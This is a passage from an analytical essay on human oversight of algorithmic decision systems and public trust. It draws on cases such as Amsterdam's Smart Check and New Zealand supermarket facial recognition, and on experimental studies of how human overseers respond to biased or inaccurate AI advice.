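The claim also raises practical difficulties. Māori belong to many tribes, and some have little connection to any tribal organisation, so it is unclear who should decide for them. The cameras scan everyone, and a store could separate Māori faces from the rest only by recording or guessing each shopper's ethnicity, which would be a new intrusion. Māori representatives could instead share control of the whole system, for example by approving the rules for the watchlist and appointing an auditor. That would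 avoid splitting up the data, but it would also give them a say over other shoppers' data, and those shoppers might want the same authority.

Webster's office has since issued a binding code on biometrics, which came into force in November 2025 and gave organisations already using biometric systems until August 2026 to comply. The code requires organisations to consider the cultural effects on Māori when they assess whether a system is proportionate, but the organisation that wants the system still carries out the assessment.

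### What the bodies could decide

| Body | What it could decide | What it could only advise on | Who decided on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council, Amsterdam | Whom to nominate as new members | Whether and how to use Smart Check | The city executive |
| Privacy Advisory Commission, Oakland | Only what to recommend | Whether to approve the cameras, and the rules for using them | The City Council |
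| Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand | Whether to take action under the Privacy Act, and binding rules on biometrics | Improvements beyond what the law requires | The company, within the law |
| Māori experts, New Zealand | Nothing | Everything | The company, within the law |

The Participation Council had the members closest to the people affected, but it could only advise. The Privacy Commissioner had binding powers, but Māori did not appoint him. Because the cases differed in both membership and powers, they can't show whether closer membership or binding powers would have done more for trust.

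A veto would have let the Participation Council stop Smart Check in March 2022, which would have saved the city much of the cost. Stopping then might also have kept the city from learning how biased its caseworkers were, because the city tested them while developing the model. A temporary veto, like the one suggested for the hospital committee, could have avoided both problems by blocking only live use until the city published the results for the model and the caseworkers.

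## Can trusted oversight still fail to protect people?

Amsterdam's welfare recipients distrusted both the city's AI model and its caseworkers, with good reason, since the city's own tests found bias in both. But people can also trust oversight that doesn't protect them, or distrust oversight that does. Trust is warranted when overseers provide the protection people rely on them for.

Distrusted oversight has sometimes helped people. In Allegheny County, child protection workers made less racially unequal decisions than the risk tool would have made alone, although most participants in the child protection workshops did not trust agencies to be unbiased. In the American policing trial, trained officers behaved more fairly, but residents barely noticed. Failures of trusted oversight are harder to spot because people are less likely to complain about them.

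### Professionals who could overrule a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up sets of numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. They also received money, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back, to simulate repaying a loan.

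The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. All the professionals earned more if their chosen applicants did more sums or paid back more money. The researchers showed those with an AI how it weighed each characteristic, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

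The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

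This weak influence was still enough to change who lost out. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar profiles. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed in favour of men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals with the generic AI made over 5,700 choices in total, and a small influence in the same direction adds up across that many choices even if they rarely defer to the AI in a particular case.

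The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions, by about the same amount whether they used either AI or none. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. An employer that removes the bias from its AI can therefore still get biased decisions.

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews or workshops afterwards. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities better than an AI. But they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

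The experiment's task, adding up numbers, is a poor stand-in for most jobs, and finding no difference in how closely people followed the two AIs doesn't show that there was none. But an employer in this position could truthfully tell a rejected woman that a human had made the decision, which most job seekers like to hear, even though the human's involvement would have done little to protect her.

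### Large mistakes that overseers leave alone

Putting a human in the loop can also make people more willing to use a system without improving its results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and chose advice from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

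Participants whose prediction was automatically set to the advice chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the advice chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions.

That confidence was misplaced. Participants were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust it, they changed it less. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the drop in accuracy when the advice came from the model could be due to chance.

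The participants had only the information the model had, most had no expertise in American schools, and they received no feedback on their performance. A doctor who has examined the patient is better placed to judge an AI's advice. In a summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova write that the trade-off between uptake and accuracy probably depends on the overseer's expertise and information, and on how reliable the system is. The extra uptake also came from people who used the advice, not from the people being assessed, so the result is better evidence of why a hospital's doctors might adopt an AI than of why patients would accept it.

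### When a second opinion helps

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell when the AI was wrong. The table shows why this is difficult. It gives the results for 100 scans, assuming that each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and that the AI and the doctor make mistakes independently. It also includes two scenarios in which the AI does worse for a particular group of patients.

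| | AI right | Doctor right | They disagree | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on average | 90 | 80 | 26 | 8 |
| Group the AI serves badly | 60 | 80 | 44 | 32 |
| Group both serve badly | 60 | 60 | 48 | 24 |

For the average patient, a doctor who always insists on her own answer lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, and one who always defers to the AI leaves it unchanged. She helps only if she can tell when she is right. For the group that the AI serves badly, she should usually overrule it, so her check would be far more useful if the hospital measured the AI's accuracy on darker skin and told her the result. The last row shows what the patient with the scan fears, which is that the doctor misjudges people like her as often as the AI does. In that case, choosing between their answers when they disagree is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

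Recent evidence on whether training or better tools can fix this is mixed at best. According to In-Mind's overview of research up to 2026, people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI gets better, and humans working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone. The overview also mentions promising exceptions, and it recommends deciding the overseer's purpose before designing her training, tools and working conditions.

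Whether people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's advice seems to matter. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI. Incorrect advice swayed them more if they saw it before making their own judgement. A hospital could easily apply this by having the doctor record her reading of a scan before the AI's answer appears. Warnings and explanations look less promising, since Gaudeul and colleagues provided both and the generic AI still shifted decisions against women.

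Proving that the machine biased a particular overseer is also hard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the company that built the AI and the employer that uses it may define fairness differently. They think expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

The EU's data protection supervisor counts oversight as effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). An institution can show that it meets this standard only by measuring outcomes with and without the overseer, as Gaudeul and colleagues did.

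### Who takes the blame

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), and argues that such rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he thinks the evidence is against this. People follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice and are poor at telling the two apart.

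If Green is right, requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the employee who has the final say. One of his examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a secret risk score in sentencing, partly because the judges would read a warning about its limits and make up their own minds. Balanced panels can lend legitimacy to a bad decision in much the same way.

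Oversight rules also shift blame. When a decision goes wrong, the person overseeing the system is the obvious one to blame, while the company that sold it and the managers who bought it get less attention. When Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition misidentified him, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The New Zealand supermarket company likewise blamed human error when its staff threw out an innocent Māori woman.

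Both explanations were partly true, because employees had failed to check properly. But the employer decides how many cases each of them gets. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, running experiments if necessary. He also wants the public to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. This is a good rule for new systems. It would also catch the likely failures in Gaudeul's experiment, which appeared only when researchers compared groups of overseers.

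His case against human overseers is too sweeping if it means they never help. The Allegheny workers apparently did, and removing them would have left families with the tool's more unequal recommendations. His point about legitimacy still holds, because an agency that hasn't tested its overseers can't know whether they are like the Allegheny workers or the professionals in the experiment.

### A hearing that changes nothing

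Critics of procedural justice research raised a related objection long before AI oversight. If people accept bad outcomes more readily after a respectful hearing, such hearings are an easy way to get bad outcomes accepted. Some critics call this acceptance false consciousness, a Marxist term for failing to see that a system works against you.

MacCoun tells of a woman whose lawyer had agreed to a settlement in her lawsuit but feared she would reject it because she wanted a proper hearing. So the judge put on his robe and had her give her account from the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She then accepted the settlement. Having a judge listen to her may have been what she most wanted. But her account could not have changed the sum, and it isn't clear that she knew this.

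A hospital could have a kind doctor phone patients, listen to their worries about the AI and never change a result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get the outcome they want. Some patients would presumably leave the call expecting more than the doctor could give them.

Defenders of the research reply that the researchers raised the danger themselves. Tom Tyler, for example, co-wrote a 1986 article arguing that people learn to care about the chance to speak rather than about control over decisions. He has also said that he describes when people defer to authorities and takes no position on whether they should. Fair procedures also have benefits when people's interests conflict and somebody has to lose. These are reasonable defenses of the researchers, but they don't help a hospital decide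 how to use the findings. MacCoun, who is sympathetic to the field, thinks its researchers have been reluctant to explore the danger.

Fair treatment doesn't always pacify people, however. In one experiment that MacCoun describes, participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair, no matter how fair the trial was. The "separatists" in Huo and colleagues' workplace survey, who identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the wider group, also gave little weight to how a supervisor treated them. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2016), a research digest, summarises an article by the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and others, who doubt that democratic governments can gain much acceptance for their policies through procedure. If they are right, institutions have less power to pacify people than the critics fear.

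The experiment with the innocent defendant also suggests that the hospital should publish how often its doctors change the AI's answer and how often those changes are right, because a courteous procedure is most likely to mislead people who can't see the results.

### Building distrust into the institution

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies assume the same of politicians, so they constrain them with elections, courts and divided powers. These safeguards are based on distrust, but they give people a reason to trust the system. Laux condenses this approach into six principles for AI oversight. The table applies them to the hospital and adds an objection that a distrustful patient might raise.

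| Principle | At the hospital | What the patient could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital shows by testing that its doctors catch the AI's mistakes | The hospital chose the test |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on repeat business | The hospital still picks them |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, in case one is biased or corrupt | They all work there |
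| Limited competence of institutions | Separate bodies check one another | None of them may listen to her |
| Justiciability and accountability | She can appeal, complain to a regulator or sue | She needs time, money and evidence |
| Transparency | The hospital discloses how its doctors check results and how well they do it | She may not believe it |

Laux admits that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors keeps them independent but leaves them less experienced. Groups can magnify their members' mistakes, and a group of two is almost always too small to gain much accuracy by pooling judgements. The EU's two-person rule for facial recognition may therefore guard against a rogue employee better than against an honest mistake.

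The proposal would help with many of the failures described in this section. Testing overseers would have revealed the bias that Gaudeul and colleagues found, and a duty to disclose whether a human really looked at the case would expose a doctor who signs without reading.

These safeguards would do less for people who distrust the institution itself, because most of them depend on someone there designing or running them honestly. Amsterdam had similar safeguards, but the Participation Council still distrusted Smart Check. Rotation can even work against such people, as it did when Amsterdam barred the old council's members from joining its successor.

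Of Laux's six principles, the right to go to court or to an outside regulator is the most useful to the patient, because she can use it without believing the hospital. The other five would help her more if people she trusts could carry them out, for example by choosing the auditor or rerunning the hospital's tests. Laux neither requires this nor rules it out.

### When people learn about the risks

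Transparency may also lower trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment in Britain in which people read about tax, welfare and bail assessment services run by humans or with the help of AI. Some descriptions of the AI stressed only its efficiency. Others highlighted one of three risks: that officials can't understand how the AI decides, that the government can't easily stop using it, or that people can't easily challenge its decisions.

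The efficient AI raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. When the description emphasized a risk, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply in all three policy areas. The researchers call this pattern "failure by success" because people can come to support a system for its early gains in efficiency and notice its drawbacks only later.

People predictably trust a system less when they read something bad about it. This matters because the risks are often real, and institutions tend to advertise the efficiency. A welfare office that announces faster decisions but doesn't mention how hard they are to challenge may have high trust for a few years, then lose it when claimants find out for themselves. Claimants who have had disputes with the office before probably already expect the difficulty.

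The drop in trust also isn't necessarily bad. If nobody can effectively challenge the AI's decisions, people who trust it less understand their situation better.

### Should a designer seek trust or only deserve it?

The EU's AI Act aims to increase people's trust in AI, partly so that more of them will use it. Laux warns that if the human overseer is ineffective, this trust is misplaced and could harm the people who have it. One might conclude that designers should focus on making oversight effective and not work on trust separately.

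Unwarranted distrust of oversight also does harm. Suppose a hospital's doctors do catch its AI's mistakes. If a patient with an undiagnosed tumour stays away because of what happened to her mother, nobody will find it. The hospital has a duty to try to reach her, and good oversight won't bring her in if she never hears about it.

But some ways of gaining trust are better than others because they work only when the oversight deserves it. If a patient can have an outside expert of her choice test the doctors, a bad result would lower her trust. A doctor's signature, a reassuring photograph or a sentence about "applicable regulations" would gain her trust just as well if the check were worthless. A designer who relies on measures like the outside test can seek trust openly.

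Courtesy fails this test, because the hospital can be polite while giving patients a worthless check. It should still be courteous, because it owes patients that whether or not they trust it more afterwards, but it shouldn't offer courtesy in place of a check. If it finds that its doctors miss the AI's mistakes on darker skin, it should tell the patients concerned, even though they will trust it less.
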